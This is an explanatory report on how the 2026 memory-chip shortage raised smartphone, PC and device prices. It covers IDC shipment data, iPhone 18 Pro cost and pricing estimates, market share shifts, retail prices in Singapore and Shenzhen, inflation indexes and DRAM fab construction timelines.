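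| Model | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4 phones at $90 | 1 phone at $99 |
| Mid-range | 4 phones at $300 | 4 phones at $330 |
| Premium | 2 phones at $1,000 | 2 phones at $1,100 |
| Phones sold | 10 | 7 |
| Revenue | $3,560 | $3,619 |
| Average price | $356 | $517 |

The average price rises by 45%, although no phone's price rises by more than 10%. Dropping the three cheap phones without changing any prices would have raised the average by 32%. Revenue grows slightly while unit sales fall by 30%. IDC forecasts a less extreme version of this pattern for the whole industry.

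IDC's totals allow a rough estimate of the same split for the real market. They imply that makers shipped about 1,267 million phones at an average of $455 in 2025, and would ship 1,055 million at $581 in 2026. If the 211 million missing phones had all been cheap models averaging $120, losing them alone would have raised the average price by 15%, to about $522. The remaining increase, from $522 to $581, is 11%. If the missing phones had averaged $200, the remaining increase would be 15%.

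By this estimate, real price increases account for roughly half of the 27.6%. That half still includes the effect of people choosing a better model than they would have bought in 2025, so the price of an unchanged phone may have risen a little less.

Shipments of phones below $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter, and IDC expected an even faster decline in the second half of the year. The decline included some phones that were still on sale at a higher price. If a $95 phone goes up to $115, for example, it leaves the under-$100 category, and someone with $95 to spend can no longer afford it.

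In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had already called this category "permanently uneconomical", because they expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 but not to return to their old level. They forecast an average smartphone price of $523, which IDC raised to $550 in May and $581 in August. The revisions suggest that IDC kept underestimating both the rise in memory prices and the brands' willingness to pass it on.

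Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, the largest quarterly fall IDC had recorded. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen by about 350% since the previous year, to about 4.5 times the earlier level. Other important parts had also become expensive.

Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reported on 3 December that IDC now expected 2026 shipments to fall by 14%, less than it had previously forecast, and the average price to rise by 28.7%, slightly more than before. A likely reason for the smaller fall is that some makers had increased production before parts became even scarcer in 2027. Shops may not have sold the extra phones, so the revision doesn't show that more people were buying.

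In December, IDC lowered its August forecast for cheap phones. It predicted that makers would ship about 180 million phones below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

The effect also varied by region. In May, IDC (2026) expected 2026 smartphone shipments to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America. In North America, 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800.

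### India

In India, where many people buy cheap phones, smartphone shipments fell by 11.1% to 33.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the average price rose by 14.4% to a record $315, according to IDC's *India’s Smartphone Shipments Fall 11.1% in Q2 2026* (2026).

| Price of phone | Change in shipments from a year earlier | Share of shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | −74.3% | 4.5%, down from 15.6% |
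| $100–200 | about level | 46.8% |
| $200–400 | −8.1% | not given |
| $400–600 | +60.3% | 8.6%, up from 4.8% |
| $600–800 | about level | not given |
| Over $800 | −5.0% | not given |

The whole decline came from the cheapest phones. Makers shipped about 5.8 million phones under $100 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.5 million a year later. That drop of 4.3 million was slightly larger than the total market's decline of 4.1 million.

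The loss of those phones also explains most of the rise in the average price. A year earlier, the average was about $275. Removing 4.3 million phones at an assumed $85 each, with nothing else changed, raises it 9% to $300. Price increases and buyers moving to better models account for only the remaining 5% or so. Many buyers probably faced a larger increase than that, because some phones went from just under $100 to just over it. This would also help explain why shipments of phones priced between $100 and $200 held steady while the overall market shrank.

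IDC says that buyers who could no longer afford entry-level phones "shifted decisively" into more expensive ones, and cites growth in the $400 to $600 price range. Probably few people who had planned to spend $90 bought a $500 phone instead, even in monthly instalments. More likely, people who would have spent $300 spent $450, and some models moved above $400 when their makers raised the price.

As with laptops, India's phone prices lagged behind the cost of memory. IDC found that brands were running out of cheaper stock and expected shipments to fall by more than 15% in the second half of the year. That period includes the autumn festival season, when brands normally offer their largest discounts. The weakening rupee would make dollar prices even higher for Indian buyers.

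The bigger brands' shipments held up better in India too. Samsung and Apple shipped about as many phones as a year earlier, while shipments by the market leader, vivo, fell by 13.9%. IDC found that Apple was short of the iPhone 15, 16 and 17, so it might have sold more with better supply.

### What the iPhone 18 Pro cost to make

On 10 August, a month before Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro, TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) estimated that the bill of materials (BOM), the total cost of a phone's parts, would be about 38% higher for the 256 GB model than for the iPhone 17 Pro. It estimated that memory made up about 34% of that cost in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 10% a year earlier.

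Based on those three numbers, Apple paid about 4.7 times as much for memory in the new phone as in the iPhone 17 Pro. If the iPhone 17 Pro's parts cost 100, memory cost 10 and everything else 90. The new phone's parts cost 138, and memory was 34% of that, or 47. Everything else cost 91, only 1% more than before, although the phone had a new processor and a better camera.

In September, TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) put the memory cost at "nearly 400% higher", or nearly five times the old level. The two figures agree if memory's share last year was slightly below 10%. Apple World Today paraphrased the estimate as up to four times, mistaking a 400% increase for a multiple of four. TrendForce also reported that Apple was negotiating lower prices for other components, which may be why the total cost of those components barely changed.

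TechInsights had made a lower estimate in dollars, PhoneArena reported. The cost of the phone's 12 gigabytes of RAM would rise from about $39 to as much as $145, and that of its 256 gigabytes of storage from about $13 to $51. PhoneArena puts the total cost of parts and manufacturing at $530 for the old phone and $726 for the new one.

The $530 must be a mistake. It is the cost of the phone without any memory, because the new memory and storage cost $196 together and $726 minus $196 is $530. Adding last year's $52 of memory gives $582 for the iPhone 17 Pro, which fits the 47% margin PhoneArena quotes for a phone priced at $1,099. Samaa TV also puts the old cost at a little over $580.

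| | TrendForce (old phone = 100) | TechInsights, with the old total corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage | 10 to 47, or 4.7 times | $52 to $196, or 3.8 times |
| Everything else | 90 to 91 | $530, unchanged |
| Total | 100 to 138, up 38% | $582 to $726, up 25% |

Using the uncorrected $530 would have given an increase of 37%, almost the same as TrendForce's figure.

Most of the difference comes from the price of memory. If the $52 of memory in the iPhone 17 Pro became 4.7 times as expensive, the new phone would cost about $774, or 33% more than the old one. TechInsights also includes manufacturing costs in its total, so any given rise in memory costs is a smaller percentage of that total. TrendForce's estimate came later and is probably closer to what Apple paid for memory that summer, though neither firm sees Apple's contracts.

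Versions with more storage became more expensive to build. Counterpoint estimated that a 1-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than the equivalent iPhone 17 Pro Max.

### What Apple charged for it

Apple (2026) announced on 9 September that the iPhone 18 Pro would start at $1,199 and the larger Pro Max at $1,299, each $100 more than before. The increases of 9.1% and 8.3% were about half the roughly 17% it had added to MacBook prices in June.

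Most forecasters had expected more:

| Source of forecast | When | iPhone 18 Pro | iPhone 18 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Pu, GF Securities | July | up to $1,399 | up to $1,499 |
| Mark Gurman, Bloomberg | August | $1,199 | $1,299 |
| TrendForce | early September | $1,249–1,299 | $1,349–1,399 |
| IDC | before the launch | at least $1,249 | at least $1,349 |
| Apple's actual price | 9 September | $1,199 | $1,299 |

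MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Price Hike Could Be Worse Than Expected* reported Pu's forecast, which was too high. His earlier forecast that starting prices would stay about the same, reported in Wccftech's *Apple's Cost Management Efforts Pay Off*, was too low. TrendForce's dollar ranges are from Apple World Today. TrendForce's own September release gives only a rise of 10% to 20%, and Apple's increase was slightly below that range. IDC had suggested a rise of $200 and admitted its error the day after the launch, in *iPhone Event* (2026).

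Gurman predicted both prices correctly. According to Notebookcheck's *iPhone 18 Pro starting price may be $1,199*, he reasoned that Apple would match the increases at Samsung and Google, and noted that Apple had already warned investors about its margins. The less accurate forecasts relied more on the cost of parts. PhoneArena, for example, calculated that Apple would need to charge about $1,371 to keep its 47% margin.

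TechInsights estimates that the iPhone 18 Pro cost $144 more to make than its predecessor, so the $100 price rise covered 69% of the extra cost. TrendForce's estimate, applied to the same $582 production cost for the predecessor, puts the increase at $221, of which the price rise covered 45%. Apple's margin on the basic model would fall from 47% to 39% using TechInsights' estimate and to 33% using TrendForce's. These margins don't account for research, advertising or the discount at which Apple sells to phone networks and shops, but they show that Apple gave up some profit.

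TrendForce had predicted that Apple would absorb higher memory costs to protect its sales and win market share. Apple also has a reason to accept a smaller profit on each phone, because every additional iPhone owner can buy apps, storage and subscriptions from it for years. IDC's statement in August that brands were passing higher costs "straight through to the shelf" doesn't apply to the basic iPhone 18 Pro.

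It may fit the versions with more storage. In Australia the starting price rose by A$100, but some larger storage options cost up to A$900 more, according to Finder's *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max*. At the ratio of Apple's Australian to American starting prices, A$900 is about US$514. That is well above Counterpoint's estimate of the extra cost of a 1-terabyte Pro Max, though the A$900 may apply to the 2-terabyte version, which has twice as much flash. Apple could keep the advertised price low and recover some of its lost margin from buyers who wanted more storage.

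People who usually wait for an older iPhone to become cheaper faced the largest percentage increase. Apple normally takes $100 off the standard iPhone when it is a year old. In September 2025, the year-old iPhone 16 cost $699. A year later, Apple instead raised the price of the iPhone 17 by $100 to $899, according to BGR's *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo*. A year-old standard iPhone thus cost 29% more than a year earlier. Dhaka Tribune's *Apple raises prices on every iPhone with 18 series launch* (2026) reports that the $100 increase applied to every model in the range.

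Apple's first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, started at $1,999. TrendForce had expected $2,099 to $2,299, and IDC said the industry had expected $2,499. Because the phone had no earlier version to compare it with, it is hard to tell from its price how much of the memory cost Apple passed on.

### Processors waiting for memory

In early August, the Taipei-based journalist Tim Culpan reported that a DRAM shortage was holding up the A20 Pro, the processor for the new iPhones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processor, had about $1 billion worth of them waiting for memory chips, according to TechSpot's *Apple's A20 Pro production is going smoothly, except DRAM supply is bottlenecking*.

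The delay was possible because Apple had changed how it joins the processor to its memory. In the new design, TSMC puts them side by side in one package early in production. TSMC can't finish the package without the DRAM, and assemblers can't finish the phone's main circuit board without the package. Apple confirmed the side-by-side layout in September and said it helps keep the processor cool.

It did not confirm the shortage. Several technology sites ran the story, but all were repeating Culpan's unnamed sources. TechSpot found some support in TSMC's accounts, which showed inventory rising from 80 to 87 days' worth in a quarter. TSMC attributed most of the increase to starting production on its new manufacturing process. That would raise inventory even if DRAM were plentiful, so the accounts are weak evidence of a delay.

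A billion dollars' worth of waiting processors is also less alarming beside Apple's production plans. At an assumed $100 each, that would be 10 million processors, enough for about 5% of the roughly 200 million phones Apple had told assemblers it planned to make over the life of this generation.

Culpan's sources still expected to meet initial demand, though they feared longer waits online and shops running out of stock. The Pro models went on sale on 18 September, nine days after Apple announced them. The shortage may well have slowed production during the summer, but there is no sign that it postponed the launch.

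Apple was in a strong position to get DRAM. It buys mainly from Micron and less from SK hynix and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'*. If a customer as large as Apple had to wait, small phone brands are unlikely to have had an easier time.

### Samsung, Google and the brands that gained share

Samsung and Google had also raised the prices of their 2026 flagships by roughly $100, according to Notebookcheck. PhoneArena gives the same increase for the base Galaxy S26, Samsung's smallest flagship, released at the start of the year. Because $100 is a larger percentage of a cheaper phone's price, the base Galaxy's price rose proportionally more than an iPhone Pro's.

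Samsung set its price before memory prices jumped in the second quarter and Apple set its price afterwards, so Apple absorbed more of the extra cost at launch. Samsung would have had to absorb a similar amount by the summer if it kept its price the same, and in late August Amazon was selling the top model, the Galaxy S26 Ultra, at a discount for $1,199. Samsung could afford this better than most because its chip division was earning record sums from the shortage.

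All three companies kept price increases below the $150 to $200 that Counterpoint had predicted in March for some flagships. Makers of cheaper phones had less choice about raising prices, and TrendForce expected Android brands in general to raise them by more than Apple.

The result was a large shift in market share. IDC's figures for the second quarter, in millions of phones, are:

| Company | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
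|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 58.0 | 62.7 | +8.1% |
| Apple | 48.4 | 55.8 | +15.3% |
| Xiaomi | 42.4 | 31.2 | −26.3% |
| OPPO | 34.9 | 28.8 | −17.5% |
| vivo | 26.3 | 21.2 | −19.4% |
| Others | 87.4 | 77.8 | −11.0% |
| All | 297.4 | 277.5 | −6.7% |

Samsung and Apple's combined market share rose from just under 36% to almost 43%. Popal and colleagues say this was mainly because both companies secured their memory early and sell many phones in which memory is a smaller part of the cost. Xiaomi was deliberately cutting its cheapest models, because selling more of them would have reduced its profit.

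Xiaomi and other Chinese brands tried to shift to more expensive phones, but buyers who know a brand for its low prices don't necessarily buy its expensive models. If the price of a Chinese flagship goes up by $150 and that of an iPhone by $100, the price gap between them shrinks by $50, or about $2 a month on a two-year payment plan. Some people will then choose the iPhone.

Part of Apple's growth in the spring came from people buying early to avoid higher prices. In August, IDC forecast that Apple's shipments would fall by 1.3% in 2026, but that its market share would rise by almost four percentage points to a record 23.6% because Android shipments would fall by 24.3%.

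Huawei kept its prices steady in China while Android competitors raised theirs, and its shipments rose by 20.9% in the second quarter. Steady prices don't explain all of that growth, because Huawei also had loyal customers at home and was adding models at more price levels.

On 21 August, Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast that shipments by the other big Chinese brands would fall by between 15% and 34% in 2026. Their losses grew in the third quarter, while Apple and Samsung gained more share.

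## What shops and buyers did, and the effect on consumer prices

Big brands such as HP could sell from stock they had bought cheaply for months and spread the cost of memory over a whole machine. Small computer shops were less able to do either. Reports from markets in Shenzhen and Singapore show how much their prices rose and how customers reacted.

### Shenzhen in July, Singapore in September

Huaqiangbei, a district of Shenzhen, is the world's largest wholesale market for electronics. Deng reported on 12 July that memory there cost three times as much as a year earlier. A vendor named Ye said the price of some memory had risen fivefold. Cai, a trader who assembles computers for gamers and companies, said only customers who urgently needed a machine would pay the new prices.

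Both traders expected further increases. Sellers have an interest in telling customers that, but wholesale chip prices in Shenzhen did rise the following month, by 13% to 14% in a single week. Ye added that people who had stockpiled memory in 2025 had made "a big fortune".

The evidence from Singapore is better because it includes prices for specific products a year apart. *Singapore PC prices surge as growing AI infrastructure competes for components* (Chee, 2026) gives The Straits Times' price checks at Sim Lim Square, a technology mall, and IDC's average prices for whole PCs. Prices in the table are in Singapore dollars.

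| Product | Period | Before | After | Rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen: memory in general | year to July 2026 | – | – | 200% | Deng's report |
| Shenzhen: some memory products | year to July 2026 | – | – | up to 400% | one vendor |
| Singapore: 32 GB DDR5 kit | August 2025 to August 2026 | $195 | $763 | 291% | shop check |
| Singapore: 1 TB internal SSD | same | $149 | $328 | 120% | shop check |
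| Singapore: 4 TB hard disk | same | $205 | $336 | 64% | shop check |
| Singapore: Nvidia 5060-series graphics card, 8 GB | same | $572 | $824 | 44% | shop check |
| Singapore: gaming desktop | second quarter, 2025 to 2026 | $1,330 | $1,860 | 39% | IDC |
| Singapore: ordinary desktop | same | $1,100 | $1,410 | 28% | IDC |
| Singapore: ordinary Windows laptop | same | $1,300 | $1,650 | 26% | IDC |
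| Singapore: gaming laptop | same | $2,460 | $2,890 | 17% | IDC |

The memory kit cost 3.9 times as much as a year earlier, within the range Ken Tam gave in Hong Kong. Chee says PC prices rose by up to 40%, but only gaming desktops went up that much. Ordinary laptops cost about a quarter more.

Higher memory and storage prices could account for all of the S$350 increase in the laptop's price. These laptops typically have 16 GB of RAM and a 512 GB SSD, half the capacity of the kit and the drive in the table. Half the kit's price increase plus half the drive's comes to S$374. The comparison is rough because the laptop prices are from spring and the parts prices are from August, and laptop makers don't pay shop prices.

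Four retailers at Sim Lim Square said their PC sales in 2026 were 20% to 80% lower than in 2025. John Soroya, whose shop R Zech Laptop had lost 80% of its sales, said the shop sometimes could not cover its rent. A competitor, Fuwell, was relying on companies and regular customers. The retailers also blamed a weak economy and international tensions, so memory prices don't explain the whole decline. Even in the bad third quarter, worldwide PC shipments fell by only about a fifth, so the worst-hit shops did far worse than the market.

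### Buying early or waiting

Bryan Fun, a sales assistant at Bizgram in the same mall, saw some customers buy expensive computers in early summer because they feared that prices would rise further. By September, with prices at a record, some customers were waiting in the hope that prices would fall in 2027.

Buying early saves money if the price rises before the buyer needs the product. A Singaporean who bought the 32 GB kit in August 2025 paid S$568 less than one who waited a year. By the summer of 2026, most of the chance to save this way had gone, at least for whole machines. In its consumer price index, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that computer prices rose 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October. A computer that cost $1,000 in July would have cost about $1,058 in October. Smartphone prices fell 1.7% in August, then rose 0.4% in September and 1.4% in October,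 returning to about their July level.

Those figures support Cooper's mid-August advice to Engadget's readers not to panic buy. Someone who replaced a working laptop then would have spent $1,000 several months early to save $58, and would have used up part of the warranty. Someone whose laptop was failing had nothing to gain by waiting until autumn. On 2 November, Parvez (2026) still called memory "wildly expensive" in *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* and expected it to stay that way for a while.

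Ho Jin Wei, an IDC analyst, told Chee that meaningful relief from high prices was more likely in 2028 or later. People whose old machines still work can save money sooner by keeping them longer. At Singapore's prices, a laptop bought for S$1,300 and kept for five years costs S$260 a year. One bought for S$1,650 and kept for six costs S$275 a year, so the extra year offsets most of the price increase.

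The research firm Gartner estimated that consumers would keep their computers about 20% longer, according to ConsumerAffairs, an American consumer news site. This is a forecast, but together with the falling sales it suggests that waiting was the most common response. Waiting is risky for people with little to spend, because Gartner also predicted that PCs under $500 could effectively disappear by 2028, so the prices some of them are waiting for might not return.

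### Adding memory or making do with less

Henry Wong's solution, putting more RAM in an old laptop, helps only if the laptop is slow because it lacks memory. At Sim Lim Square, 16 GB cost about S$380, less than a quarter of the price of an ordinary new laptop. The saving shrinks quickly for larger upgrades. BGR's *Is There Any Point In Buying A Laptop With 8GB RAM* (2026) put the price of 128 GB of DDR5 at over $3,300, more than most complete laptops cost. It is unclear how many people upgraded, since the evidence is mostly anecdotes like Wong's.

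Tom's Guide's *Buying a laptop in 2026 is complicated* recommends new business laptops with memory slots, including a Lenovo ThinkPad T14 at $1,023. iFixit's *Why Repairability Is So Important During RAMageddon* points to LPCAMM2, a replaceable module with many of the advantages of soldered memory. iFixit sells repair parts and tools, so it gains when people fix and upgrade their machines, but its argument is sound for anyone who expects memory to get cheaper during the laptop's life.

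Advice conflicted most over laptops with only 8 GB of memory. In *RAM prices are crazy high*, James (2026) told Engadget's readers on 20 October that the shortage would keep such laptops on sale, but advised against buying one. Tom's Guide agreed, except for people who only browse the web and stream video, and considered 16 GB essential if the memory is soldered. But BGR suggested that an 8 GB Acer Aspire for $429 could get a buyer on a budget through the shortage. According to iFixit, Microsoft had recommended 16 GB for Windows 11 but began saying that 8 GB was fine. Microsoft also earns money from Windows on cheap laptops, so its change of mind isn't strong evidence that 8 GB had become enough.

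The ThinkPad costs 2.4 times as much as the Acer. If the ThinkPad lasts five years, the Acer needs to last just over two years to cost the same per year. James's warning is therefore right for someone who wants to keep a laptop with soldered memory for a long time and run several programs at once, but too strict for someone who mainly reads email or needs a cheap machine until prices fall.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, advised shoppers not to pay for extra RAM and storage they won't use. Its article *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* (2026) doesn't specify how much counts as extra. The advice makes sense for most people choosing between 16 and 32 GB, but using it to justify buying only 8 GB would contradict James and Tom's Guide.

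### Older models, refurbished machines and sales

Consumer Reports and ConsumerAffairs both recommended buying last year's models or refurbished ones. An older model saves money if the shop still bases its price on cheaper parts. There is good evidence that this happened with gaming laptops in Singapore, whose average price rose 17%, compared with 39% for gaming desktops. IDC attributed the smaller increase partly to discounts on old stock, so enough people must have bought discounted machines to hold down the average.

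Refurbished machines were a less certain bargain, because when new computers cost more, more people want used ones and sellers can charge more for them. Apple raised the prices of its refurbished products, which iFixit called "spiteful". There is also no sign of a rush to buy used computers at Sim Lim Square, where Soroya's shop lost 80% of its sales even though it sold both new and refurbished machines.

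Consumer Reports also suggested waiting for big sales such as Black Friday, and US price data give this some support. The price index for computers fell 4.0% between September and December 2025 and rose 3.1% in January, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data page, *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). Holiday discounts are the likely reason. But PC makers still had plenty of cheap memory that winter, so discounts in late 2026 might be smaller.

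### What the official indexes showed

The US consumer price index shows much less of a rise than shop prices do. The weight in the table is the share of household spending that the index assigns to each item.

| US consumer prices | Weight, June 2026 | Year to July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, peripherals and smart home assistants | 0.298% | +3.9% | +3.8% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
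| Smartphones | part of a 0.407% group | −10.9% | −1.7% | +0.4% | +1.4% |
| Computer software and accessories | 0.031% | +21.2% | −2.2% | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| All items | 100% | +3.4% | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.4% |

The weights and annual changes come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' July figures. Computer prices rose almost as much in August as in the whole year to July. There is no annual figure for October because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau from collecting prices in October 2025.

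The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) reports that communication prices rose 2.3% in August, mostly because mobile phone service became 5.9% more expensive, while phones themselves became cheaper. OpenBrand, a private company that tracks American retail prices, has a single index for phones, tablets, computers and printers. That index rose just 0.18% in August, which is consistent with the official figures, because they show a rise of 3.8% for computers but only 0.1% for all information technology goods, including phones.

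In China, consumer prices rose 0.8% in the year to August, up from 0.5% in July. RTHK (2026) reported that Dong Lijuan, a statistician at the National Bureau of Statistics, listed higher smartphone and computer prices among several reasons for the rise and linked them to demand for computing power. The explanation included no separate figure for either product. Factory prices for computers, communication equipment and other electronics rose 5.3% over the year, according to Sxcoal's *China Aug CPI up 0.8% YoY, PPI up 3.8%*, but that category covers far more than laptops and phones.

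Chinese and American phone prices probably differed because different companies dominate the two markets. Many Android brands in China raised prices during the first half of the year. In the United States, Apple didn't raise iPhone prices until September, and the smartphone index began to rise that month.

### Adjusting for quality

Statisticians try to measure what the same product costs from month to month. This is difficult with phones and computers because shops keep replacing old models with better ones. Statisticians can estimate what the improvements are worth and subtract that amount from the new model's price.

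Suppose a $900 phone with a better camera and processor replaces an $800 model, and statisticians value the improvements at $150. They compare $750 with $800 and record a 6% fall, although the buyer pays 12.5% more. This is how the American smartphone index can fall by 10.9% in a year when hardly anyone notices phones getting cheaper. The computer index fell from 100 in December 2007 to 35.1 in September 2025. Laptop prices did not fall by 65% over that period, but the index also counts how much better laptops became.

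The same adjustment can show a price increase even when the listed price hasn't changed. If a laptop still costs $900 but has 8 GB of memory instead of 16, and the missing memory is worth $100, the index should show a rise of 11%. The size of the rise depends on the value assigned to memory. If the statisticians still used the pre-shortage value of $25, they would record a rise of less than 3%.

American computer prices rose by 3.9% in the index, while IDC expected the average PC to cost 20% more in 2026. One reason for the difference is that the index adjusts for quality. Another is that IDC's average rises when cheap models disappear, whereas the index tries to compare similar products. The official category also includes peripherals and smart speakers, whose prices may have risen at a different rate. IDC's figure is more useful for judging what a shopper had to pay in August, while the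 index is better for judging how much the price of a given level of performance had changed.

### Why overall inflation moved so little

An item's effect on inflation is roughly its weight multiplied by its price change. Computers had a weight of 0.298%, so their 3.9% rise added only about 0.01 percentage points to American inflation of 3.4%. Even a 40% rise would have added 0.12 points. Cheaper phones subtracted about 0.05 points, so computers and phones together slightly lowered inflation in the year to July. Petrol, which rose 24.6% and has a much larger weight, added about 0.8 points.

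Aurobindo Ghosh, an assistant professor of finance at Singapore Management University, made the same point about weights in Singapore. Shoppers may see it differently. Eric Johnson of Columbia Business School said in CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* that "phones are the new milk," meaning that people judge the cost of living partly by what phones cost. He was speaking in August, when the official smartphone index was well below its level a year earlier.

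The effect is larger in the other main American measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% inflation target. Video and information processing equipment makes up 2.4% of core PCE, which excludes food and energy, and its prices rose 12.2% in the year to July, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (2026). Between 2015 and 2019, they fell 6.5% a year. The Minneapolis Fed calculated that this swing was enough to add 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation.

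That number is relative to a normal year, when falling equipment prices would have pulled inflation down. The 12.2% rise accounts for about 0.3 points (2.4% × 12.2%), and the absence of the usual fall accounts for the rest. *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (The News International, 2026) reports that core PCE inflation was 3.3% in July and that the same study put the effect of tariffs at 0.2 to 0.4 points. By this measure, AI's demand for hardware raised inflation about as much as tariffs did.

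The two indexes differ largely because of their weights. The investment firm PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* found that the technology products with rising prices count for more in PCE. Computers, software, accessories, and video and audio products together make up less than 0.8% of the core consumer price index. Higher device prices therefore barely moved consumer price inflation, but the same isn't true of core PCE. In July, many economists expected AI investment to add about half a point to core consumer prices by the end of 2026, according to PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*.

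### Consoles and cars

Prices also rose for games consoles, which contain both RAM and flash storage. Microsoft raised the price of the Xbox Series X from $650 to $800, or 23%, and Sony raised PlayStation 5 prices by $100 to $150, according to Consumer Reports. Nintendo also raised the price of the Switch 2. The largest percentage increases were sometimes on the cheapest devices. For example, Amazon's Echo Dot smart speaker went from $50 to $80, a rise of 60%.

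The effect on car prices is harder to establish. Edward Wilford of the research firm Omdia told Consumer Reports that a car contained $100 to $300 worth of memory, compared with $50 to $100 five years earlier, partly because cars now have more electronics. He estimated that costs overall had risen by $2,000 to $3,000 per car, but that includes other chips, other components and suppliers' mark-ups, so memory was a small part of the increase.

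Car buyers had not seen prices rise by $2,000 to $3,000 in 2026. That would be 4% to 6% of the price of a $50,000 car, while the official American price index for new vehicles rose only 0.5% in the year to July and 0.7% in the year to October. Carmakers may have absorbed some of the cost, and some of it probably built up over several years. Patrick Manzi, chief economist of the National Automobile Dealers Association, believed that electronics were pushing up car prices but had no exact numbers.

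## Why chipmakers could not quickly make more

DRAM makers increased their output in 2026, but by less than a fivefold rise in price would normally bring. In June, Micron expected worldwide DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s that year. In the autumn, it forecast growth in the low 20s for both 2027 and 2028, Evertiq reported.

Output growing at 22% a year takes about three and a half years to double. On SK hynix's October earnings call, managers said customers wanted more than twice as much memory as the company could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Customers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the real gap was probably smaller. But even if they wanted only 50% more than the company could supply, supply would take about two years to catch up, assuming demand stayed flat.

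### From approval to finished chips

A memory factory needs a site with building permits, a very large electricity supply and plenty of water. Builders put up the shell and fit out a clean room, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits. Engineers then install the production machines and run test wafers until enough of the chips work. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and usually takes months to finish.

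PC makers also spend months checking the electrical signals, heat and compatibility of a new supplier's DRAM before using it in products, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*.

SK hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, is a good example of a fast project. The company approved it in April 2024, at a planned cost of more than 20 trillion won, to make HBM and other advanced DRAM. Construction began the same month, and the company planned to start mass production in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. SK hynix opened the plant slightly early, in October 2025, and started moving in tools (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). A year later, it was aiming for full capacity by the end of 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

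M15X therefore took 18 months to build. The plan allowed another nine to eleven months between the first tools and mass production, and full capacity was due about 32 months after approval. SK hynix already had three factories on the site, which made construction quicker. Its other new plants take longer:

| SK hynix plant | Approved | Construction starts | First clean room | Approval to clean room |
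|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | April 2024 | October 2025 | 18 months |
| Y1, Yongin | July 2024 | February 2025 | February 2027 | 31 months |
| M17, Cheongju | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2028 | 28 months |
| Y2, Yongin | August 2026 | July 2027 | June 2029 | 34 months |

SK hynix expects to finish the first clean room at M17, one of its two new Korean plants, in December 2028, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). The other plant, Y2, will open in June 2029 at the earliest, the date Cooper gave Engadget's readers for both plants. Customers will get chips later than these dates. If installing tools and testing take as long as SK hynix planned for M15X, M17 would start mass production in autumn 2029 and Y2 in spring 2030.

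A factory's opening date may also apply to only a small part of it. Y1 will have two building shells and six clean rooms (Evertiq, 2026), but only one clean room is due in February 2027. SK hynix plans to spend 21.6 trillion won by the end of 2030 on further construction, including the other five clean rooms. That brings the cost of the building to about 31 trillion won, excluding tools.

American projects can be even slower. Micron broke ground on its first New York factory in January 2026 and doesn't expect it to produce wafers until 2030. The company blames long building times, a shortage of skilled construction workers, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure.

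### Faster ways to increase output

Buying a finished building saves construction time, but installing tools, testing production and shipping chips in volume still takes more than a year. In March 2026 Micron completed its purchase of a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip. It expects to ship meaningful quantities from there in mid-2027, about 15 months later. The purchase gives Micron more room for DRAM but adds no clean-room space to the industry as a whole. Micron has also started building a second clean room of similar size on the site.

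A chipmaker can add tools if it has free floor space, as SK hynix did at M15X, or replace old tools with faster ones. Micron was working with its suppliers to get tools sooner, and signed a multi-year agreement with ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. But floor space was running out. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), finance chief Mark Murphy said construction spending would grow faster than equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and 2027 because the company needed more clean rooms.

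Chipmakers have long increased a factory's memory output mainly by moving to finer manufacturing processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. Micron expected its newest process, 1γ (one-gamma), to account for most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026 and is due to start volume production with the next one in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). SK hynix was also moving production quickly to its newest process.

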